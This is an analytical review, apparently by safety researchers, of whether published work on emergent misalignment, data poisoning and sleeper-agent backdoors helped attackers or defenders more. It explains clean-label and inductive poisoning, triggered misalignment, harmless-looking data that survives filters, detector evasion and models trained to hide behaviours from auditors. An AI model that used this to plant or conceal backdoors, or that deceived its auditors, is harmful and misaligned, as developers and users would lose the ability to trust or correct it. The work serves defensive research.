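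Referee 2's argument does hold for refusal itself. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models to stop refusing requests in one area, and the models then refused less in some others. The paper calls this emergent misalignment, but it measures only refusals, so it doesn't show that the models became malicious towards people who asked harmless questions. Even refusal may involve more than a single switch, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

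A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Arditi and colleagues had shown that refusal, a very general behaviour, can depend on a single direction in a model's activations. A reader might have wondered whether narrow training could shift other general behaviours too. Later researchers used a similar technique to find a direction for misalignment. But nothing in the refusal work suggested that training on flawed Python code would make a model misaligned.

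Referee 2 also pointed out that in a realistic case only a small fraction of the training data would be bad, and that the paper hadn't tested this. This question matters more to attackers than the dispute over novelty. The authors agreed that emergent misalignment was unlikely when practitioners curate their data carefully.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers while keeping the size of the dataset constant. They saw mild misalignment once bad answers made up a quarter of a set of health advice or three quarters of a set of code. In a set of 6,000 examples, that would be 1,500 and 4,500 bad answers. Yan and colleagues needed only 52 poisoned examples to slant a model's answers about a politician. Wang and colleagues caution that their figures aren't a lower limit, and cite Wan and colleagues' work on instruction tuning as a reason to think that smaller fractions could do harm.

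### What an attacker would gain

What emergent misalignment adds depends on what the attacker controls and wants. Someone who wants help with a crime needs a model that obeys. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can produce one, while an emergently misaligned model might give the attacker dangerous advice. Someone who uploads a tampered model can train it to behave in a specific way when it sees a specific trigger, which is more useful than broad misalignment unless the attacker has no particular aim.

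Emergent misalignment best suits a saboteur who can add data to another organisation's fine-tuning set and would be satisfied with almost any damage, such as a customer-service assistant that insults people. It gives this saboteur a new technique, because the bad examples needn't resemble the behaviour they cause, and a reviewer who looks for insults or threats won't find any. Wang and colleagues consider a related case, in which a malicious person uses a developer's fine-tuning service to poison a model with data that is incorrect but otherwise looks innocuous.

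The gain is small, however. On the OpenAI figures, the saboteur would have to corrupt a large part of the dataset. A developer who then trained on a few hundred good examples would undo most of the damage, even without knowing about it, and an ordinary test of the finished model would have a good chance of finding what was left. The saboteur also can't choose what the model will say. Earlier poisoning methods need less data and give more control, which matters to a saboteur with a specific goal.

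Emergent misalignment was a new technique, but it adds little marginal uplift for most purposes. Few attackers would have thought of it on their own, so q is close to zero. The fine-tuning is easy, so c is fairly high even for people with little skill. But the formula also multiplies by the increase in the chance of success, which is small because the technique usually works less well than what was already available.

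The paper and its successors provide more evidence about emergent misalignment than techniques for causing it, and much of that evidence would discourage an attacker. They show that the effect is real, occurs with many kinds of data and doesn't depend on a weakness in safety training. These findings matter a good deal to developers because they make accidental misalignment more plausible. The same experiments show that the effect varies widely between models, needs a lot of data and fades quickly under further training. Knowing this could save an attacker some wasted effort, but it isn't much of an advantage.

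The evidence about filters is more useful to an attacker, since an outsider can't easily find out which datasets a company's classifiers will pass. Qi and colleagues had already published a similar result in 2023. The emergent misalignment result extends it to data that would be harder to block, because a filter strict enough to reject every flawed program or mistaken piece of advice would also reject a lot of honest work.

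Emergent misalignment probably made its biggest difference by attracting attention. In their second reply, a little over seven months after publication, Betley and colleagues counted 72 citations and noted that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published follow-up work. Referee 1 wondered, based only on a resemblance, whether the incidents in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" were emergent misalignment occurring outside the laboratory.

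Some of the attention may be due to the name. Referee 2 complained that "emergent misalignment" was hype and misused a term from the study of complex systems. The paper kept the term, at first because other papers had already adopted it, and later because language-model researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear only in larger models. Hendrycks had made a similar complaint about the sleeper-agent paper, but he was describing a new presentation of an old problem, whereas emergent misalignment was a new problem.

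Referee 1's prediction about poisoning has partly come true. Domingues and colleagues tested 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, most of them on recognisable subjects. Researchers made these datasets to study the effect and usually trained on the whole dataset, which is very different from slipping a few examples into someone else's. But anyone who reads this work will learn that a dataset may be unsafe even if each example in it looks harmless, and that idea is more promising for an attacker than insecure code.

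## Can harmless-looking training data plant hidden behaviour?

People who check training data for poison look for bad examples, such as wrong labels, insults or dangerous advice. If a model can infer a bad behaviour from examples that don't contain it, these checks will miss the attack. Recent model-organism papers have come close to showing that this can happen, mostly in small fine-tuning experiments. The best evidence from a large production model comes from an accident.

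### Correct labels and altered pictures

Research on harmless-looking poisoned data predates model organisms. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) described clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example has the correct label. The attacker doesn't need to control the labelling and could leave poisoned pictures on the web for a developer to collect.

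One demonstration used a network that sorts pictures into dogs and fish. Suppose the attacker wants the network to call a particular fish photograph, t, a dog. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, b, and looks for a slightly altered version, p:

**p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²**

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image just before it assigns a label. The first term makes p's representation similar to the fish's. The second keeps p looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between them. A human labeller will correctly call p a dog. When the victim trains on p, the network learns to label that region of its representation "dog", and the fish photograph lies in the same region.

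One such picture in a training set of about 1,800 was enough. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack 1,099 times with different targets and succeeded every time, while accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2% on average. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up partly explains the perfect score, because the victim retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures. In another experiment, the victim retrained the whole network, and the early layers changed so that a single poisoned picture was again grouped with its proper class. With about 50 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

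The attacker also needed to know the victim's model, including its weights. The attack could cause only one wrong answer, on one picture chosen in advance, and had no trigger to use on other inputs. Later researchers removed some of these limits. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, aimed the attack at models the attacker couldn't see, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first success against networks the victim trained from scratch. By 2023, Wan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had combined correct labels with triggers in text.

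Earlier data-poisoning research already showed attackers how to make poisoned examples that a labeller would accept. But the examples in all of these attacks contained something extra, either a tiny alteration that the attacker had computed from a neural network or a trigger placed in the text. In most of the newer model-organism work, the model learns from the ordinary meaning of the examples and then generalises further than a reader would expect.

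### Triggers that nobody chose

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined whether common remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, really remove it. Their bad data, which includes insecure code, recipes with poisonous ingredients and false answers to trivia questions, doesn't look harmless, but its effect on the finished model can escape notice.

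The researchers tried three remedies: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so the model is less likely to behave badly elsewhere. They also retested a dataset from the original emergent misalignment work, in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching.

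After these procedures, models mostly did well on the usual test questions. The researchers then reworded the questions or added instructions so that the prompts shared a feature with the bad training data, such as its subject or format.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data mixed with insecure code (one fifth insecure) | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
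| The same | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cues alone don't explain these rates. For example, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers even when the questions had the teaching cue.

The third row is weak evidence for hidden misbehaviour. Its 0.41% rate is higher than an untouched model's but too low to be much use to an attacker, and most of the misbehaviour came from two of the eight questions. Wang and colleagues' finding that a small amount of good training repairs these models therefore needs only a small correction.

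Mixing insecure code with other data gave a much stronger result, and it lowers the estimate of how much bad data a saboteur would need. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment only when three quarters of a code dataset was bad. Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment when only 5% of the data was insecure code, provided the prompt contained a cue. The saboteur would need users to include that cue, but users of a coding assistant routinely write code-like prompts.

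The fourth row qualifies the result of the educational control in the original work, which seemed to show that an innocent purpose prevents emergent misalignment. In GPT-4.1, the innocent purpose partly hid the misalignment, but in GPT-4o, questions with the teaching cue produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

Inoculation prompting gave the least predictable results. An instruction could bring the misbehaviour back even if it meant the opposite of the one used in training or shared only a few words with it. In one experiment, models whose training differed only in its random starting point responded very differently to the same instruction, with some showing the planted persona in none of their answers and others in 90%. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona much more thoroughly. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment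 under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers with the reasoning included reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

The new element here is the trigger, which the model learns by accident from whatever distinguishes the bad data. Even this had a precedent in the original emergent misalignment experiments, where GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled its coding data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests the effect is fairly ordinary. In all twelve settings tested, questions further from the training data in the original model's internal representation produced less misbehaviour after fine-tuning. An attacker could use this relationship to estimate what would trigger the behaviour, and so could a developer who knew which data was bad.

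Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments a toy setting, but they also describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline and models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. After safety training, misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the models as agents. Conditional misalignment can therefore occur outside small fine-tuning experiments. Neither study tested whether an attacker could produce it on purpose at that scale.

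### Lessons from fictional people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an assistant can acquire behaviour from stories about humans. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In some, the helper is insulted and from then on gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. An automated tester then held ordinary conversations with each model about situations that weren't in the stories. The tester turned rude halfway through 720 conversations with each model and stayed polite in another 720.

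When 100 of the stories (1.7%) showed sabotage, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of the rude conversations and none of the polite ones. Training on more sabotage stories raised the rate in rude conversations further. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning gave harmful advice in 0.3% of the rude conversations, and a version trained only on benign stories did so in 0.9%.

The researchers found a similar but less tidy pattern in Kimi-K2.6. Even without fine-tuning, it sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users. After reading some of those conversations, the researchers concluded that the model was treating the insult as an objection and abandoning its earlier, safer advice. Because this might also have inflated the GPT-4.1 result, they ran a further test with fixed user messages and found a similar pattern.

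A careful reviewer could find the bad behaviour in the 100 stories, because the stories show it. They are somewhat hard to screen out, though, because the advice is only subtly wrong and people in fiction often behave badly. A filter that removed every story with a treacherous character would also remove a lot of good fiction. Still, leaving the behaviour out of the data would conceal it better.

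In a second experiment, the training stories showed helpers giving good advice about either spreadsheets or emotional troubles, and only the helpers' body language suggested which they enjoyed. Two other models screened out any story whose narration stated the preference. Before training on any of the stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time, and a version trained on neutral stories chose it 43% of the time. The rate was 66% after training on stories about people who seemed to like spreadsheets and 16% after stories about people who seemed to dislike them. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

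This experiment clearly shows a model acting on something that the text only implies. But a preference for spreadsheets is harmless, there was no trigger, and the researchers trained on a whole dataset of such stories. The sabotage experiment had a harmful behaviour and a trigger, but its stories showed the behaviour openly. An attacker would want a harmful, triggered behaviour that the stories only imply, without needing a whole dataset of them, and neither experiment establishes that these features can be combined.

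A reviewer would find it hard to anticipate some of the influences on the model. In further experiments, the assistant picked up more quirks from characters who resembled it. It also adopted the quirks of helpers associated with elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from other universities, although the affiliation played no part in the stories.

The data is the main new element. Behaviour shown by a human character in a story carried over to an assistant in a chat, which is a bigger change of setting than the transfer between tasks that Wan and colleagues had reported. The trigger is an event in the conversation rather than a fixed phrase, which makes it similar to the topic and style triggers that were public before 2024. The method also doesn't reduce the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs, since Yan and colleagues had already slanted a model's answers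 by poisoning a far smaller share of its data.

The evidence beyond small, specially written datasets is mixed. Simple triggered behaviours survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But in a base model, characters' quirks transferred much more weakly when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling pre-training data. This suggests that an attacker would find it harder to influence a model by putting stories on the web.

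### Backdoors the model works out for itself

Betley, Cocola and colleagues proposed inductive backdoors in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). *Story Imprinting* describes these as backdoors that a model learns by generalising rather than memorising. The attacker's training examples therefore don't have to spell out the behaviour or, in the purest case, the trigger.

The broader effect, called weird generalisation, needs no trigger. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century. A list of bird names would not alarm a reviewer, though it would look odd in a general assistant's training data.

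Dubiński and colleagues used a more dangerous example in their inoculation experiments. The training set contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers to personal questions, each consistent with Hitler's biography. Each answer is harmless on its own (one names a favourite composer), and all 90 questions include the same unusual formatting request. After training, GPT-4.1 normally still identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt included the formatting request, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned.

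Of the experiments described so far, this comes closest to planting a harmful hidden behaviour with harmless-looking data. A filter that examined one example at a time would be unlikely to flag any of them. A person who read the 90 answers together might well recognise the man, and the repeated format would make the answers easy to collect. The trigger was also ordinary in that it appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer the character and his general malice, but not what would activate them.

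A trigger that the model infers would go further beyond the older literature. *Lilith* (2026), a security paper, says that researchers have mostly measured backdoor success with the exact trigger used in training. Some had tested changes to a known trigger, such as its size or opacity, but *Lilith* also studies triggers that the victim's model never saw. Betley, Cocola and colleagues had already studied such triggers in language models, using a different method, so both their trigger and their data have a good claim to be new. The planted behaviour, a model that turns malicious on cue, was already familiar.

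It is unclear how dependable the method is. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post, tested whether putting examples in the prompt, without training on them, could produce a similar effect. This worked in three open models for personas based on the Terminator films and on US presidents, but failed with the original datasets about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Because the test involved no training, the failures don't refute the fine-tuning results, but they do suggest that the choice of material matters a great deal.

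The same post describes models fine-tuned to adopt a persona only when a tag is present. Evidence against the persona cut the rate at which the models claimed its identity from 60% to 0% when the evidence was tagged, but raised it to 72% when the evidence was untagged. This fits the usual explanation of why backdoors survive later training.

It may be difficult, though, to make a behaviour appear only when triggered. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad financial advice, with a trigger in every example, and concluded that plain fine-tuning might not be enough to turn an arbitrary trigger into an effective backdoor. Adding a term to the training objective did confine the behaviour to the trigger, but someone who only contributes data can't do that. The victim's own data may also help confine a behaviour, since the stories and the Hitler answers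 were both mixed with many ordinary examples, and both behaviours appeared mostly when triggered. General ways of restraining training seem less useful for this. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that two common ones, low-rank fine-tuning and weight decay, generally reduced the spread of a trait only by making the model learn it less well.

All this evidence on inductive backdoors and tagged personas comes from small fine-tuning experiments or from prompts. An attacker could develop the idea, but would have little assurance that a few harmless-looking facts would have the same effect in a large developer's full training run.

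### Can a reviewer tell?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause a chosen behaviour that a reader couldn't foresee. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Earlier papers had found only dozens of such datasets.

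The researchers then showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers, who predicted the side effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. So data can get past an expert human reader fairly often, but a model used as a reviewer would catch much of it. However, larger models weren't reliably better, and a real reviewer would have a harder task because they wouldn't be told which behaviour to consider or whether there was one to find.

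A dataset could count towards the 6,575 by raising the behaviour only slightly above its normal range, as long as at least three answers showed it. The search fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each small dataset alone. Many of the effects carried over to larger models and other model families. But these experiments didn't require a trigger, and they don't show what would happen if somebody slipped the same examples into a much larger dataset.

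Some of the methods behind the collection use subliminal learning, which is closer to clean-label poisoning than the stories are. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, researchers tell one model to have a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as number sequences. A second model trained on the numbers sometimes acquires the trait, though no reader could find any sign of cats in them. Researchers have reproduced the effect in OpenAI models and in two small open ones. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the model. If that is right, an attacker couldn't rely on subliminal learning when the victim trains the whole model.

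Draganov and colleagues (2026) made a version that is harder to spot. According to Ye and colleagues, Draganov's team had a model with a hidden trait answer ordinary prompts, then used a keyword filter and another model to remove every answer that mentioned or hinted at the trait. The remaining data could still transmit feelings about particular people or organisations, and even backdoors. This is the most direct challenge to data inspection, because the effect survived the filtering.

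There is little evidence from outside the laboratory, but Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The data had looked like ordinary training material, and the problem came to light only after the model's release. Harmless-looking data can therefore change a large production model in an unwanted way and get past a developer's checks, but this case doesn't show that an outsider could have chosen the change or put it behind a trigger.

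Getting poison past the filters may be the easier part of an attack when the dataset is huge. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoors entered through pre-training data, argue that an effective filter would need to catch nearly all the poison. Filtering is even harder if the examples look suspicious only when read together. But developers can also check the model itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning from changes in a model's internal activity. A developer could use such tools without having noticed anything wrong with the data.

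### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model appears to work for its users but favours a particular actor, such as a company, an official or a government, when it has the chance. The research organisation Forethought has proposed an agenda for defending against such models. Secret loyalty is said to extend the backdoor threat, and it differs from earlier backdoors mainly in the planted behaviour. In *BadNets*, the attacker chose a fixed wrong answer for every triggered input. A loyal model would have to infer what would help the actor in each situation, and perhaps when helping would be too conspicuous. Its trigger would also be vaguer, since any situation that affected the actor's interests might activate it.

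Parts of this were public before 2024. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had trained models to write slanted summaries, and Yan and colleagues had trained a chat model to be hostile to one politician. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, an outside company trains a bank's loan classifier and keeps a key that lets it change any decision. Favouring someone when triggered was therefore an old idea. Pursuing someone's interests across unfamiliar situations would be new, but that depends at least as much on the model's abilities as on how the attacker trains it.

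The experiments on harmless-looking data support only a modest version of the threat, in which the data plants an attitude or preference. The spreadsheet stories changed a model's choices by implying an attitude, and Draganov and colleagues transmitted feelings about named entities through filtered data. Ye and colleagues found that methods based on subliminal learning worked better for preferences than for more open-ended behaviour. An attacker might therefore be able to plant a liking for someone more easily than a disposition to scheme on their behalf. An attacker who could only contribute data might also have no way to check which of the two the model had learned until it was in use.

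## Did defenders learn more than attackers?

The uplift formula can also measure how much a paper helps defenders, if the chance of stopping an attack replaces the chance of carrying one out. A paper helps defenders less if they already knew of the danger. It helps them more if it brings new people to the problem or, in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, if somebody can find a fix and spread it.

The discovery of emergent misalignment does fairly well by these standards. It surprised specialists, and OpenAI's researchers found that a little more training on good examples can repair the model. Any developer can afford that training, although the model may still be misaligned under some conditions.

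This question is harder to answer for "Sleeper Agents". When the paper came out in January 2024, a US government programme had already been paying researchers to look for backdoors for about four years.

### The TrojAI baseline

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme (TrojAI) in February 2019 and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that many organisations take finished models from outside suppliers and can't see the training data. TrojAI therefore concentrated on checking models after training.

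Teams competed in rounds. NIST and other testers trained a set of clean and trojaned models, kept some hidden, and had each team's software estimate the probability that a hidden model contained a trojan. One of the main scores was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text models, object detectors, reinforcement-learning agents and malware scanners. A round on large language models followed in April 2024.

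The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that would make the model misbehave, and needs much more computing. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew. They list its results for 17 rounds, and the best team scored between 0.86 and 1 in all but one, a round on network traffic where the best score was 0.71. The details of the method mattered a good deal, since three teams' versions scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 in the same image round.

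Four teams had a perfect score in the language-model round, yet the report's summary calls large language models "a security crisis". This apparent contradiction is mostly due to the test models, in which each trojan had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response phrase. The official test also included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time.

BAIT, the scanner that won the round for a team from Purdue and its partners, depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response. If a model has learned to produce a particular sentence, each word of it strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a response to some ordinary prompts and looks for an unusually predictable continuation. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, its average score was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But BAIT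 has no such sentence to find if the model writes a different insecure program each time.

Weaker backdoors could also evade the winning detectors. The testers ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 language models whose trojans worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector did roughly as well as guessing. But in a similar experiment on question-answering models, the median score fell by less than 0.05.

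False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. A model trained on clean data can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which a detector may flag as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in one round, and adapting them to a new kind of task took a lot of work.

### Removing what a detector finds

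A user who finds a trojan can throw the model away, but that may waste a very expensive model. TrojAI took on repair in 2022 and held repair rounds in June and October 2024. A good repair has to remove the planted behaviour and leave everything else intact, so the testers multiplied two ratios:

**fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)**

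A repair that cut the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and kept 90% of the model's accuracy would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with results on a standard exam covering many subjects.

On image classifiers, a simple method that pruned weights scored 0.52. The research institute SRI developed a method that corrects a network's internal activity as it processes each input. This method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures), and the trigger then worked only 7% of the time. However, SRI developed it using 144 trojaned street-sign classifiers, and a real defender seldom has a supply of models with similar trojans.

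Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Repair methods can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that nothing is left. This is broadly consistent with earlier results for fine-pruning and fine-mixing, which did well in published tests but came with no guarantee.

The baseline is what defenders knew in January 2024, before TrojAI had held its language-model round or either of its repair rounds. Its researchers knew that models could contain backdoors and regarded removing them as an open problem, but they had not tested whether a chat model's safety training would remove them.

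### Detectors that needed something to detect

Defenders can test detectors on model organisms. The models are less useful to attackers, because anyone can look up the trigger for the backdoor in a downloaded model.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used sleeper agents to test linear probes, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts. A linear probe is a direction in a model's internal activity. The researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activity on contrasting inputs, none of which contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They then scored each new input by how far the activity it produced pointed in that direction. A high score meant the model was probably about to misbehave.

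According to Matsuoka, the probes' reported ROC-AUC was above 0.99, including when the contrasting inputs were generic. This is striking because the defender's main handicap is not knowing the trigger.

However, the probe can only react once the trigger is in the input, so it can monitor a model in use but can't certify one in advance. Even a probe with a very high score may raise too many false alarms for monitoring. If it catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and one input in a million contains the trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Matsuoka adds that the signal might be missing in another family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

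Ordinary trojaned models might have served as well. TrojAI's testers tried probes on 40 language models with fixed triggers and responses. Using the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. Most of the variation was explained by one choice in how the trojan was trained, with an average of 0.998 for one version and 0.865 for the other.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Its sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, could tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not affect the behaviour, so a defender who switched them off might not stop it. TrojAI's trial of sparse autoencoders, on one clean and one poisoned model, was inconclusive.

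Classical trojans were therefore enough to show that a trigger leaves a detectable trace inside a language model. But TrojAI's testers fitted their probes to inputs that contained the trigger, and a real defender wouldn't have those inputs. The generic probe may work on sleeper agents because those models represent something general, such as being about to break the rules, while a model that merely switches to French may have no equivalent. If so, sleeper agents were needed to discover that the generic probe works. Trying it on classical trojans would be a simple test.

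The case for needing sleeper agents is weaker for the Microsoft scanner described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the observations that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and that their attention and output patterns change when the trigger is present. The scanner gets the model to leak memorised text, picks out strings that keep recurring, and ranks them by how strongly they produce those changes. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

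Matsuoka reports detecting 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. In a harder test on six models that write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them. Older kinds of model could have supported most of this work, because the fixed-output models in the main test are essentially classical trojans, and Schuster and colleagues had already planted insecure code suggestions in 2021.

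The scanner may struggle when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was a topic discussed in a certain tone. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. This tested only the idea that random sampling leaks the poison, not the complete scanner. Microsoft is also cautious in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describing the research as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models.

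Some of the evidence is much thinner. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a public reproduction of a sleeper agent on five prompts, collecting 40 responses, half of them with the trigger. The triggered model always gives the same short hostile reply, which a text search could find.

### Auditing models that won't confess

An auditor has a more open task than a scanner because the auditor must find out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it and through conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not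 to confess.

The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and summaries from an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
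| Conversation and a helper that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation and a helper that gets the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation and a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools only exchange text with the model. Tools that look inside the model raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference on models taught by demonstration. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good clues that the auditor failed to use.

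These figures aren't comparable with TrojAI's detection scores. All 56 models have something to find and the audit assumes this, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. Even a successful audit could leave a developer with nine wrong suspicions. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, though, and a stronger auditor might do better.

The case for needing model organisms is strongest here, because classical trojans couldn't have replaced these models. A model that outputs a fixed phrase gives an auditor no motive or pattern to work out and no denials to get past. The slanted chat models that Yan and colleagues made in 2023 come closer, but nobody had trained them to conceal the slant.

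An attacker can read the same results and learn which models were hardest to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also released the process for making those models, including how they trained them not to confess. Defensive research has produced methods useful to attackers before. One TrojAI team wanted to understand why trigger inversion usually worked, and in doing so developed GRASP, a way of planting trojans that trigger inversion has difficulty finding.

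### Who needed the warning?

A sceptic could say that the sleeper-agent paper warned people who were already looking for backdoors. IARPA had announced its TrojAI programme almost five years earlier, and NIST ran a public leaderboard that anyone could enter. The paper doesn't deserve credit for TrojAI's move to language models either, since Reese and colleagues say the move became possible when Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023.

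The objection works for the general idea of a backdoor but less well for the result about safety training. Reese and colleagues had every reason to feel warned already, yet they take the result as grounds for re-evaluating how developers do safety training. They acknowledge that they had little opportunity to study the fine-tuning stages of language models.

Other researchers had heard less about backdoors, and TrojAI's managers involved the wider research community less than they had hoped. Since 2024, people at Anthropic and Microsoft have built detectors and audits, and Bullwinkel and colleagues name sleeper agents as their target. Some of them would surely have worked on the problem anyway as language models spread, so the Sleeper Agents paper deserves only part of the credit for this work.

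The lack of a remedy is the more serious objection. When somebody finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can send every user the same patch. Reese and colleagues point out that trojans differ from model to model in both trigger and behaviour, so each suspect model needs its own investigation. Matsuoka is a little more hopeful and thinks specialised removal can reduce the risk under defined conditions, even though ordinary safety training isn't dependable.

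Defenders probably still learned more than attackers from the sleeper-agent work. Both learned that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. An attacker could use that finding only with access to a model or its data, but any developer could respond by no longer treating safety training as proof that a model was clean. Defenders also got models on which to test detection methods, which led to the generic probe and helped lead to larger collections such as AuditBench. Their actual protection improved much less than their knowledge, because nearly all the tests used backdoors that researchers had planted themselves.

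### The defences still missing

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, sets out what defenders would need to counter secret loyalties. The author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and wants defenders to practise before then. In the proposed experiments, a red team plants a loyalty or a password that unlocks bad behaviour, and a blue team tries to detect it.

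How hard this is depends on the company's security. In the best case, the company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits its models, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. One proposal for dividing additional research effort gives about 40% to this case and 55% to companies that do everything except track the data. The remaining 5% goes to companies that only audit, which the proposal describes as probably the current practice at leading companies. That share is small because machine-learning techniques can't stop someone from swapping the model.

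Several of the open questions concern a password the defender doesn't know. One idea is to train ten other passwords into the model, then train them out again in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. Another is to add a master password that overrides all the rest and include it whenever the model is used. Another open question is whether tools that read a model's internal activity could reliably find a password-triggered loyalty without the password, or at least detect the password when it appears. The results from probes on sleeper agents are encouraging for detecting the password, but those models had much simpler behaviours than a loyalty that adapts to circumstances.

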